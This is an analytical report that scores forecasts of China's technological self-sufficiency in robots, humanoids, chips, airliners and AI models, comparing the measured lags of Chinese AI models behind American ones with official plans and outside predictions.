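The most often quoted figure is 90%, which Blaugher and colleagues give as the share of its ball screws that China imports. In Cheung's testimony, though, 90% is the share of China's planetary roller screw market that Japanese and European makers held in 2022. That covers one demanding type of screw and may include screws that foreign firms made in China. Cheung reports that four out of five planetary roller screws sold in China in 2023 were imported.

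The estimate of 80 to 90% for middling parts is also weakly supported. Nikkei Asia's March 2025 article *Elon Musk and China chase humanoid dreams with echoes of EV buildup* attributes it to Joseph Li of the asset manager C Capital, who was talking about motors and reducers.

Foreign robot companies depend on Chinese parts too. Sun reports in the South China Morning Post that the American firms Tesla and Figure buy many of their actuators, joints and ball screws from suppliers in China. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of world capacity at 40% for both precision bearings and encoders, and at 90% for the permanent magnets in motors. China can have these shares and still depend on imports because parts with the same name come in different grades. McKinsey also counts capacity by country, so its figures may include foreign-owned factories in China.

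A count of mechanical parts also misses a newer kind of dependence. MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes a humanoid industry that is localizing its hardware quickly but relies on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia. Cheung lists Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, three leading Chinese humanoid makers, among the firms that train their robots with Nvidia's models. In 2015 the planners named motors, reducers, sensors and control systems as the parts to master. A Chinese firm could now buy all its gears at home and still need an American supplier to train its robots.

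### What outsiders forecast

Every September the International Federation of Robotics, whose members include foreign robot makers, forecasts how many robots factories worldwide will install that year. The outcomes of two of its recent forecasts are known, and two research teams made predictions about the Chinese share that can be checked.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
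| September 2024 | International Federation of Robotics' *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide* | 541,000 robots worldwide in 2024 | About 542,000 |
| May 2025 | Boullenois and colleagues | Chinese firms keep gaining share in the coming years | Down from 57% to 55% in 2025 |
| September 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | 575,000 robots worldwide in 2025 | 603,000 |
| November 2025 | Blaugher and colleagues | Chinese brands miss 70% in 2025 | 55% |

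The first forecast was almost exact, but the federation expected the market to level off, so a forecast of no change would have done about as well. The forecast for 2025 was 5% too low, even though two-thirds of the year had passed when it was made. The federation expected a gain of 33,000 robots, and the gain was about 61,000. China accounted for 59,000 of that, so the error was mostly about China. It is weak evidence about indigenization, because foreign brands grew faster than Chinese ones during the boom.

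Boullenois and colleagues made a forecast about Chinese industry in general over several years, so one bad year for robot makers does not refute it. Blaugher and colleagues based their prediction on checkable figures. Chinese brands needed to gain 18.4 points in a year, and their best annual gain in MIR's data was nine. The prediction was sound, but it was easy to make with only weeks of the year left.

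Chinese officials did better with a revenue target. The government's December 2021 plan for the robot industry called for revenue to grow by more than 20% a year up to 2025. According to Xinhua Daily Telegraph, growth averaged over 20% a year over the past five years, and revenue passed 300 billion yuan in 2025. However, the industry ministry both drew up the plan and supplied the revenue figure.

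### Humanoid robots shipped and humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots have arms, legs and hands arranged roughly like a person's, so in principle they can do jobs designed for people. Tesla showed a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus, in 2022. In guidance published in November 2023, China's industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a mature, secure supply chain by 2027.

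Whether China met the 2025 date depends on what counts as mass production. The phrase in the guidance, 批量生产, can also mean production in batches, which a company might claim after making a few hundred robots. China met that standard. Nikkei Asia reports that several Chinese companies said in 2024 they had begun delivering humanoids to electric car makers, and by most counts Chinese firms shipped thousands in 2025, far more than their American rivals.

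The date was much too early by the stricter standard of commercial use. According to a federation release on the trade site Metrology News, China's current five-year plan forecasts that humanoids will become a commercial product only towards the end of the period, which runs to 2030. If that happens in 2029 or 2030, the slip ratio against the 2023 guidance will be 3 to 3.5.

Shipment counts don't measure how many robots do people's jobs, because some robots go to laboratories, shows and training centres. Robots learn manual skills from recordings of movement and touch, which are expensive to collect because people often have to repeat the same action thousands of times in sensor gloves. In 2025, China opened a 130,000-square-foot data collection factory in Tianjin. A humanoid working there would count as shipped, but it would produce training data. Experts told Nikkei Asia that putting humanoids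 in factories was like an internship.

Chinese officials seem to agree that useful work is the harder part. In June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies launched a campaign to create more than 100 high-value uses for humanoids and similar robots by the end of the year. They would have little need for such a campaign if thousands of humanoids were already doing useful work. Ordinary industrial robots are far ahead in this respect. Xinhua Daily Telegraph reports that Chinese brands' robots are already used in 253 categories of industry, more than half of those in the national classification.

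Foreign humanoid makers have been too optimistic as well. In early 2025 Elon Musk said he was confident that Tesla would make thousands of humanoids by the end of the year. He almost certainly missed that target, because Tesla staff were still visiting Chinese parts makers in 2026 to prepare for mass production, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Musk had a reason to be optimistic, since Tesla's profits had plunged in 2024 and he was presenting its humanoid, Optimus, as important to the company's future.

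Two forecasts about Tesla fared better. Xu Xuecheng, a scientist at a humanoid research centre in Ningbo, told Sun that the trade war between China and the US would probably put Tesla's production plan on hold. The plan ran late, though the trade war may not have been the cause. Paul Gong, an analyst at the bank UBS, predicted in March 2025 that Tesla's robots would rely on Chinese suppliers, and the company's visits to parts makers are consistent with his prediction. Banks' best-known forecasts of humanoid shipments run to 2030 or later, so it is too early to judge them.

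Local governments' targets need checking before anyone scores them. Nikkei Asia reports that Shanghai wanted a robot industry worth 1 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and Cheung's testimony lists a target of over 2 trillion yuan for Jiangsu province. Together, the two targets are about ten times the revenue of China's entire robot industry in 2025. Either the two governments were counting much more than robots, or a translation error inflated the figures tenfold, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million.

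## How have forecasts of China's lag in AI models fared?

In 2023 and 2024 several prominent observers put Chinese AI models two or three years behind American ones. Chinese firms matched the leading American models of that period in seven to 14 months. Forecasters who then expected the gap to vanish have been wrong so far too. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model was 93 days behind, by the count of the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

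Raschka's figure is for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models closely resembles the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Most measurements of one gap are therefore rough measurements of the other.

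### Months behind, and whose chips

Indigenization in the strict sense depends on whether Chinese firms can build and run AI models without foreign technology, not on how far those models trail. The Beijing start-up Moonshot owns its Kimi models and can improve them, so they pass the ownership test, but some of their inputs are foreign. In *AI*, a commentary on the industry, Parekh (2026) lists three inputs that came from the United States: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and the answers of American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own in a practice called distillation.

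A smaller lag in AI models does not necessarily mean less dependence on foreign technology. If Chinese labs lose their Nvidia chips and switch to Huawei's, their models may fall further behind while depending less on foreign technology. A forecast that China will catch up could also come true while its labs still use Nvidia chips.

### How to turn test scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on a given day, its researchers take the best Chinese model's score, find the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, and count the time since. They treat scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

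Raschka applies much the same method to single releases, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the American company Anthropic had reached the same score with Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December this lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

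A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when someone releases a better model. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced the sharpest drop. Its V3 model of December 2024 was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* Raschka puts its next model, R1, released in January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind. The two figures come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, but most of the change is real. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had introduced that type only in September 2024. Estimates of the gap made at New Year and a month later would therefore have differed greatly.

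The lag can also look different in months than in points. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed by four months on average, and by eight points. It also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The measured lag was only four months because the leading models had just improved faster than usual. When American progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability.

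Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) expresses the gap between open and closed models as the length of task they can finish. It estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can finish tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

### One model, several lags

Estimates of the lag depend as much on the choice of test as on the method. The tracker put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March 2026, which implies that GLM-5.2 came out around mid-June. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also evaluated the model. According to a summary by NIST, its parent agency, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its skill at cyberattacks was similar to that of Anthropic's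 Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyberattacks.

Other groups' estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities are somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

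| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | GLM-5.2, all skills, mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2, cyber only, mid-2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Open models, cyber only, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
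| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |

The measured lag is too short, partly because developers can tune models to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Companies also choose which results to publish. Moonshot's own comparison showed Kimi K3, its flagship of July 2026, beating Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and the stronger Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The same month, the American and British institutes published a joint cyber evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack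 ability, study shows* (2026).

The largest distortion may come from models that outsiders can't test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If an American lab keeps a model private for six months, the measured lag won't include those six months.

The lag can also come out too long because Raschka dates a model from the public release of its weights, and a company may already have been selling online access to it. Scores are uncertain too, and a small error can move the starting date of the lag by months. Epoch AI gave the July 2025 version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model 145.3 points, with a plausible range of 141.9 to 148.4. At 145.3, the count starts in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and the lag in mid-December was eight months. At 148.4, the count would start in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and the lag would be about four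 months.

### The State Council's 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued a separate plan for AI. China Daily's *人工智能规划* (2017) summarised its three steps.

| Deadline | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China's AI technology and its use catch up with the world's leading level | Missed |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, progress towards an "intelligent society" | Too vague for a firm grade |
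| 2030 | One of the world's major AI innovation centres | Not yet due |

The first step is the easiest to score. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Chinese labs had nothing comparable until the next year. *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China five years after the plan. By Epoch AI's index, every leading model from 2023 to 2025 was American. If meeting the target requires no lag at all, the slip ratio is already at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3. A lenient scorer could treat a lag of three or four months as level, which would mean China met the target at about the time of R1, roughly five years late.

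The planners may not have had chatbots in mind. The industry ministry's follow-up three-year action plan included concrete metrics for 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Those metrics covered products such as speech and face recognition, so Chinese firms could have met all of them and still missed the shift to large language models.

On the second step, R1 was arguably a major breakthrough, and it came in the first month of the deadline year. It was also a quick and efficient version of something OpenAI had shown four months earlier. The plan also set two output targets for 2025. The core AI industry was to produce more than 400 billion yuan a year, as Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported, and related industries more than 5 trillion. Chinese officials put the core industry above 500 billion yuan in 2023, so by their own count China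 passed the smaller target early. As with the robot revenue target, the government set the goal and also decides what belongs to the industry. Services count equally toward output whether they run on Nvidia or Huawei chips.

The meaning of the third step depends partly on translation. China Daily wrote "one of the major" centres, while DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) says China will become the world's primary one. China could already claim to be a major centre, since its companies lead the world in open-weight models. To become the primary centre, Chinese labs would have to overtake American ones, which no index has shown them doing.

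### What outsiders estimated

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made one of the best-known early forecasts in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He estimated the percentage split of power between China and America in four kinds of AI and projected each five years ahead. He expected China to go from parity to a 60–40 lead in internet services, and from 60–40 to 80–20 in perception, such as face and speech recognition. He put America's lead at 90–10 in both business software and autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, and expected it to shrink to 70–30 in business software and disappear in autonomous machines.

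The forecast can't be scored because no agreed measure exists for any of these balances. Its bigger weakness is that none of the four kinds of AI was a general-purpose language model. Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China's data and hard-driving entrepreneurs would count for more. Instead, new discoveries kept coming, mostly from American labs, and Chinese firms had to catch up.

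Later estimates gave China's lag in years or months. Most described the present, but they also implied forecasts. For example, if China was two years behind in May 2024, Chinese firms should match that month's best American model in May 2026.

| Made | Who | Estimated lag | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 2 or 3 years | Chinese firms passed GPT-4 (March 2023) after 14 months |
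| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman | About 2 years | They matched Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) after 10 months |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2 or 3 years | They nearly matched GPT-4o (May 2024) after 7 months |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | About 3 months in some core technologies | The overall lag was never under 4 months in 2023–25 |
| May 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 6 to 12 months in the most dangerous cyber skills | 4 to 7 months on cyber tests generally |
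| June 2026 | Dborin | None by 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| July 2026 | Analysts in the Hong Kong press | "Weeks" | 95 days for Kimi K3 |

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) disputed the claim that regulating AI would let China overtake the United States, and a long Chinese lag supports its argument. Its estimate of a two-year lag may have been accurate when it was published in June 2023. Epoch AI's data begin that January, so its method could not have detected a lag that long. As a forecast, the estimate was too pessimistic about China. A two-year lag meant that a Chinese model would match GPT-4 in March 2025 at the earliest, 21 months after publication, but it took 11 months, a slip ratio of about 0.5. Hutcheson's remark that Chinese lithography was "decades behind" had the same problem, because a follower can make the same progress much faster than the leader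 did.

Tsai and Schmidt did worse, and their timing was unlucky. They spoke in April 2024, when China had gone 13 months without matching GPT-4. That was the longest such wait in Epoch AI's series, and it was just ending. DeepSeek V3 then matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on SemiAnalysis's composite of tests. Schmidt's estimate had implied that China would not match GPT-4o until at least May 2026, so the slip ratio is 0.3.

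Estimates of China's lag fell sharply after R1. Lee told Reuters in March 2025 that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind in everything. That earlier estimate was close to Epoch AI's seven-month average, and his revised one was a little too favourable to China, at least for models overall.

Amodei's range was more accurate than it first appeared. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared it with Kimi K3, which came out ten weeks after his forecast and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But his forecast was about cyber capabilities, where K3 did badly. The October figure of six to seven months is at the bottom of his range. His company sells closed models and benefits if people believe open ones are well behind, so it is unsurprising that his range leans slightly toward a longer lag.

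The boldest of the 2026 forecasts, Dborin's *Prediction*, extended a shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's count, published that day, put the lag at 93 days. The two used different versions of the index, but a three-month lag is too large for that to matter much. Dborin had also averaged the gap over 18 separate tests and found it flat at just under five months. Assuming it would stay there would have overestimated the lag by about 50 days, a smaller error than the 93 days from extending the trend.

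Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would risk the same mistake. They show the length of tasks that open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but few trends in this field have lasted that long.

The July forecast is hard to score fairly because it gave no exact figure. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap to within "weeks". Raschka's figure for the gap, 95 days, is nearly 14 weeks, which is probably longer than the analysts meant. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer in November, at nine weeks.

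### Will the lag grow from here?

The case for a longer lag rests on events in November 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences meant to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

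In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from 3–6 months to nine.

A nine-month lag is plausible even if Chinese engineers do as well as before. If a lab releases a model every six months, each three months behind a steadily improving leader, its lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six. With 12 months between releases, the lag ranges from three to 15 months and averages nine. The national lag would grow by less, because it depends on the best Chinese model available and labs release at different times, though the rule affects many labs at once.

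The counterargument is that the labs have coped with scarce computing before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, combined. Yet Zhipu was only about four to six months behind the following summer. Efficiency explains part of that. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times the size. Ideas also spread through published research and open-weight models, which anyone can study.

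The effect of the new limits depends on how much of the short lag came from efficiency and how much from rented chips and distillation. If it came mostly from efficiency, the limits should add a few months to it at most. If it came mostly from rented chips and distillation, the measurements from 2024 to 2026 were made under conditions that no longer hold, and extrapolating from them would be a mistake. Z.ai's delay is weak evidence for the second view, since its distillation problem began before the rule took effect. It is only one model, though, and companies that want the limits lifted have reason to describe them as painful.

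Either side could be right for a time. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap repeatedly widens when American labs introduce a new method, as they did with reasoning models, and narrows as others learn it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, similarly expects "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. Neither view implies that the lag will disappear or grow without limit.

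The chip curbs may also change how much China depends on foreign chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say that the curbs reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own. Triolo made the same argument about chipmaking machines, where it has held up fairly well.

The nine-month forecast will be easy to check in November 2027. The lag will be shorter than nine months if the best Chinese model then matches an American one released after February 2027. A separate check would be whether the lab trained the Chinese model on Chinese chips.

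## Do the errors lean one way, and why?

Chinese planners were too optimistic about market shares, but their forecasts of dates and totals were too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. Foreign forecasters also erred in both directions, depending partly on when they made their forecasts.

The table pools 55 forecasts whose outcomes are clear enough to score. "Too much" means that China achieved less than forecast, or did so later. A dated forecast is about right if the event happened in the forecast year or range, or in the year before a deadline. A forecast of a total is about right if it was within 2% of the actual figure.

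| Who forecast | What they forecast | Years ahead | Too much | About right | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese planners | Shares of the home market | 5 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Chinese planners | Dates, totals and adoption | 3 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| COMAC and its airline customers | C919 first flight and deliveries | Under 1 to 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| IC Insights and SEMI | China's share of chip supply or capacity | 2 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
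| Other analysts and consultants | Memory chips, C919 deliveries | Under 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| American intelligence and defence officials | First atomic test, bomb-grade uranium, first stealth fighter | Under 1 to 11 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Observers of AI, 2023–24 | When China would match an American model | 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Observers of AI, 2025–26 | Size of China's lag | Under 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

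In total, 30 forecasts overestimated indigenization and 15 underestimated it. The table's rows are more informative than these totals, which mean little because they depend on how many forecasts of each kind happened to survive.

### Do official targets expect too much?

The market-share targets were mostly too high. Planners set ten of the 12 targets in the top row too high, seven of them by 20 points or more. The 12 targets cover chips, chipmaking machines, machine tools, robots (for both 2020 and 2025), robot parts, farm machinery (overall and high-end), airliners, medical devices, renewable energy equipment and electric cars. The planners aimed too low only on renewable equipment, by about 15 points, and on electric cars, by 11. The median signed error is +22 points, using the middle of the three medical device figures.

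If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least ten of 12 would be overestimates about 2% of the time. But the targets are not independent, since three of them are for robots. When the targets are grouped by industry, the planners overestimated in six of eight industries, and at least six overestimates would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The case for a lean therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as their number. The Commission's wider selection, in which China met two of 23 share targets, also supports a lean.

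The planners' dates and totals show no such lean. The C919, the widebody, their engine, the space station and parity in AI came late or have yet to come, but graphene, the cruise ship, wind and solar capacity and two electric car targets came early. The optimism in the market shares therefore doesn't extend to Chinese plans in general.

The way people collect forecasts may exaggerate the lean toward over-optimism. Kott and Perconti say their study did not look for "false negatives", technologies that arrived though nobody had forecast them. The Green Book has the same gap. It set only vague goals for drones, although the Chinese firm DJI already held half of the North American market in 2015, according to Blaugher and colleagues. The 2015 plan also left out AI. A list of targets misses successes like these, so it makes planners look more over-optimistic about Chinese industry as a whole than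 they were.

Some targets, including those for ship equipment, high-end transformers and ball screws, are missing from the 12 because the published results cover only part of the product or give a wide range. Most of those results point to shortfalls, so including them would probably strengthen the lean.

### Do market analysts come close?

IC Insights' five forecasts of China's share of its own chip market missed by an average of two percentage points, but the share was barely moving, so even small misses were large relative to the change. The forecasts of 2019, 2020 and 2021 expected gains of 5.2, 5.0 and 3.5 points, and the actual gains were about 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5. The progress ratios (actual gain divided by expected gain) were therefore about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Chinese planners' ratios were about 0.7 for industrial robots and airliners, so IC Insights did no better by this measure.

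For chips themselves, the analysts' forecasts were more accurate than the planners'. The planners projected that the share would rise eight percentage points between 2015 and 2020, but it barely rose.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one firm's forecasts of one slow-moving ratio. Consultants paid by Huawei were much too optimistic about memory chips. Nobody seems to have published a comparable series of forecasts for Chinese brands' share of electric cars or robots. Those shares rose quickly, so a forecast based on the recent trend would have been too low. The claim that analysts' forecasts come close is therefore well supported for China's total chip supply but has hardly been tested elsewhere.

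### Do foreigners who say "not for many years" expect too little?

The secret American estimates of China's first atomic test are the best evidence, because analysts kept forecasting the same event until it happened. Two of the six estimates put the test too early, three were right and one put it too late. American officials also expected China to have bomb-grade uranium later than it did, and Gates made the same mistake about the stealth fighter. In all, American officials underestimated China three times and overestimated it twice, but eight forecasts are too few to establish a lean.

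In AI, the direction of the errors changed with the news. All three estimates from 2023 and 2024 overstated China's lag behind the US. One came from Alibaba's chairman, so the pessimism was not only foreign. Two of the three were made at the end of China's longest wait to match an American model. After DeepSeek's R1 closed much of the gap, three of the next four forecasts understated the lag. Both groups of forecasters seem to have assumed that the latest few months were typical.

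Forecasts by rival companies are almost untested. ASML's chiefs gave dates in the mid-2030s, which have not yet arrived. Hutcheson's 2015 judgement about chipmaking machines was right for 2020 but only partly right for 2025.

The definition of arrival matters most for first prototypes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that SMEE built a prototype lithography machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has not sold it commercially since. A sceptic who predicted in 2010 that China would not have such a machine for many years was wrong within a year if a prototype counts, but is still right if the machine has to be sold commercially.

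Announcements cause a similar problem. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Xizhi, a Chinese machine that draws circuits with an electron beam, works point by point, which is too slow for mass production. Counting it as a chipmaking breakthrough would wrongly make sceptics look mistaken. Optimists have also been wrong about prototypes. In March 2025, Chinese media carried claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed them.

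The forecasts that can be scored early are also a biased sample. A forecast that something won't happen within 15 years can be proved wrong at any time, but it can be proved right only after 15 years, so the long-range sceptics whose forecasts already have a result are mostly the ones who were wrong. Shorter forecasts have this problem too. Prieto (2023) found that only 69 of the 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had a clear answer by June 2023.

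### What the forecasting platforms got right

Forecasters routinely attach probabilities to predictions about Chinese technology only on forecasting platforms. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explains that crowds are good at forecasting specific, near-term events but struggle with the broad questions that matter to policymakers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, therefore broke its scenarios of US–China relations into measurable pieces, such as the volume of trade, for the 1,000 members of its platform, Foretell. Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. The platform's questions about chips are narrow for the same reason.

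| Question | Crowd's final forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will SMEE list a new lithography machine on its website in 2022? | 3% | No |
| What share of SMIC's 2021 revenue will come from chips at 28 nm or smaller? | 12.5%, with an 80% range of 5.4% to 23.7% | 15.1% |
| How much will US chip exports to China be worth? | 11% for more than $5.7 billion; $4.5–5.1 billion most likely | More than $5.7 billion |
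| Will a Chinese organization make immersion machines that process 140 wafers an hour before 2026? | 37% | Almost certainly no |

The crowd forecast a 3% chance of a yes on the top question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022). The company did not list one, so the forecast had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009. The question was easy to settle by checking a product page, but a company can have a machine without listing it.

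The crowd's forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* was 2.6 points too low, though the result was well within the forecast's range. The percentage was 18.2% and 18.6% in the last two quarters of 2021, according to the Initiative. If it stayed at that level, the crowd's forecast of 15.8% for the year to mid-2022 was also too low.

The export forecast, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative collected in early 2021, was poor. Its squared errors across the five ranges add up to 1.02, worse than the 0.80 it would have scored by giving each range an equal 20%. The crowd expected China to buy fewer American chips than it did, but a boom in demand could explain that without any change in how well Chinese firms could replace those chips.

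The lithography forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) looks too high, because the question excluded prototypes and SMIC was still testing its first domestic immersion machine in late 2025. The platform did not score the question, which gave forecasters less reason than usual to be careful, and stopped taking forecasts 13 months before the deadline.

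RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* then compared the crowd with a panel of experts. The panel was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the same title. These four results point in different directions and all concern chips, so they offer no evidence of a general lean and none about aircraft or AI. Good Judgment Open, another large platform, seems to have no resolved question about Chinese chips.

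Metaculus has more ambitious questions, but they are still open. On *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), the forecasters' median date was November 2027, with half of the probability between September 2025 and October 2030. They gave a 68% chance of yes before 2028 on *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023), and an 85% chance of yes on *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023).

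Based on ASML's history, the AI Futures Project forecasts commercial EUV production in China in the late 2030s, about ten years after the Metaculus median. Much of that difference comes from wording. The Metaculus question requires a "fully functional" machine, and a single prototype might qualify, while the AI Futures Project forecast requires machines that produce chips in volume. If a prototype prints working chips in 2028 and factories adopt the machine in 2038, both forecasts will have been nearly right.

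### Why China did well in some industries and badly in others

Forecasters who correct for the direction of past errors still need to know when to expect exceptions. Blaugher and colleagues name four factors that separated the successes of Made in China 2025 from the failures, and Boullenois and colleagues name three. The economist Keun Lee proposed another, how fast a technology changes. Each fits some cases but not others.

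| Factor | Expected effect | Case that fits | Case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| High barriers to entry (Commission) | Slows China | Airliners | Space missions, mostly on time |
| Foreign firms share technology (Commission) | Speeds China | High-speed trains | Airliners, late despite joint ventures |
| Strong foreign incumbents (Commission) | Slow China | High-end farm machinery | High-speed trains |
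| Progress depends on basic research (Commission) | Slows China | New materials | New drugs |
| High capital intensity (Rhodium) | Speeds China | Ships | Advanced chips |
| Large home demand (Rhodium) | Speeds China | Electric cars | Machine tools |
| No established leader (Rhodium) | Speeds China | Electric cars | Ships, a success despite strong foreign yards |
| Technology turns over quickly (Lee) | Speeds China | Batteries | Advanced chips |

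The Commission's staff and the Rhodium team seem to disagree about money. The staff treat heavy upfront investment as a barrier, while the Rhodium team finds that Chinese firms gained most where production needs a lot of capital. Both could be right. Chinese shipyards received an estimated $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, and by 2015 China was the largest shipbuilder. State-led investment in chips passed $150 billion by 2024. It bought factories, and China's share of world capacity for older types of logic chip rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, but it did not buy the know-how for the most advanced chips, which a few foreign firms guard. The obstacle in chips and airliners may therefore be knowledge more than money.

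Technology transfer depends on what China can offer foreign firms or threaten them with. Foreign train makers handed over designs in exchange for a share of the largest rail expansion in the world. In chips, China's exporters needed foreign components, so officials were unwilling to shut out foreign chipmakers to force a transfer. Joint ventures do not guarantee success, because a foreign partner may supply working parts without teaching anyone how to design or certify them. General Electric and the state aircraft company AVIC formed a joint venture in 2011 that supplied the C919's electronics, and the plane still came three years late.

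Foreign incumbents keep their advantage only while they can sell in China. Chinese farmers kept buying John Deere machines despite subsidies for domestic ones, because the foreign machines were more reliable and came with better service. But Chinese cotton-picking machines now dominate the home market, which they took over after the United States restricted dealings with organisations that use forced Uyghur labour in Xinjiang, where China grows most of its cotton.

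Of the possible explanations for the errors, dependence on basic research explains the least. New drugs depend heavily on it, but China met its drug targets easily and approved five drugs of a new type in 2023, compared with two in all the years before 2013. Machine tools improve largely through experience on the factory floor, which should suit China, but they had the largest error among the 12 market shares.

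Seven factors is also too many for ten sectors. Both teams chose their factors after seeing the results, and with that much freedom some combination will fit almost any outcome. Rhodium's rule is especially loose because it requires only "one or more" of its three conditions, so chips and airliners, which each meet two, satisfy it. Requiring all three would pick out electric cars but miss ships and trains.

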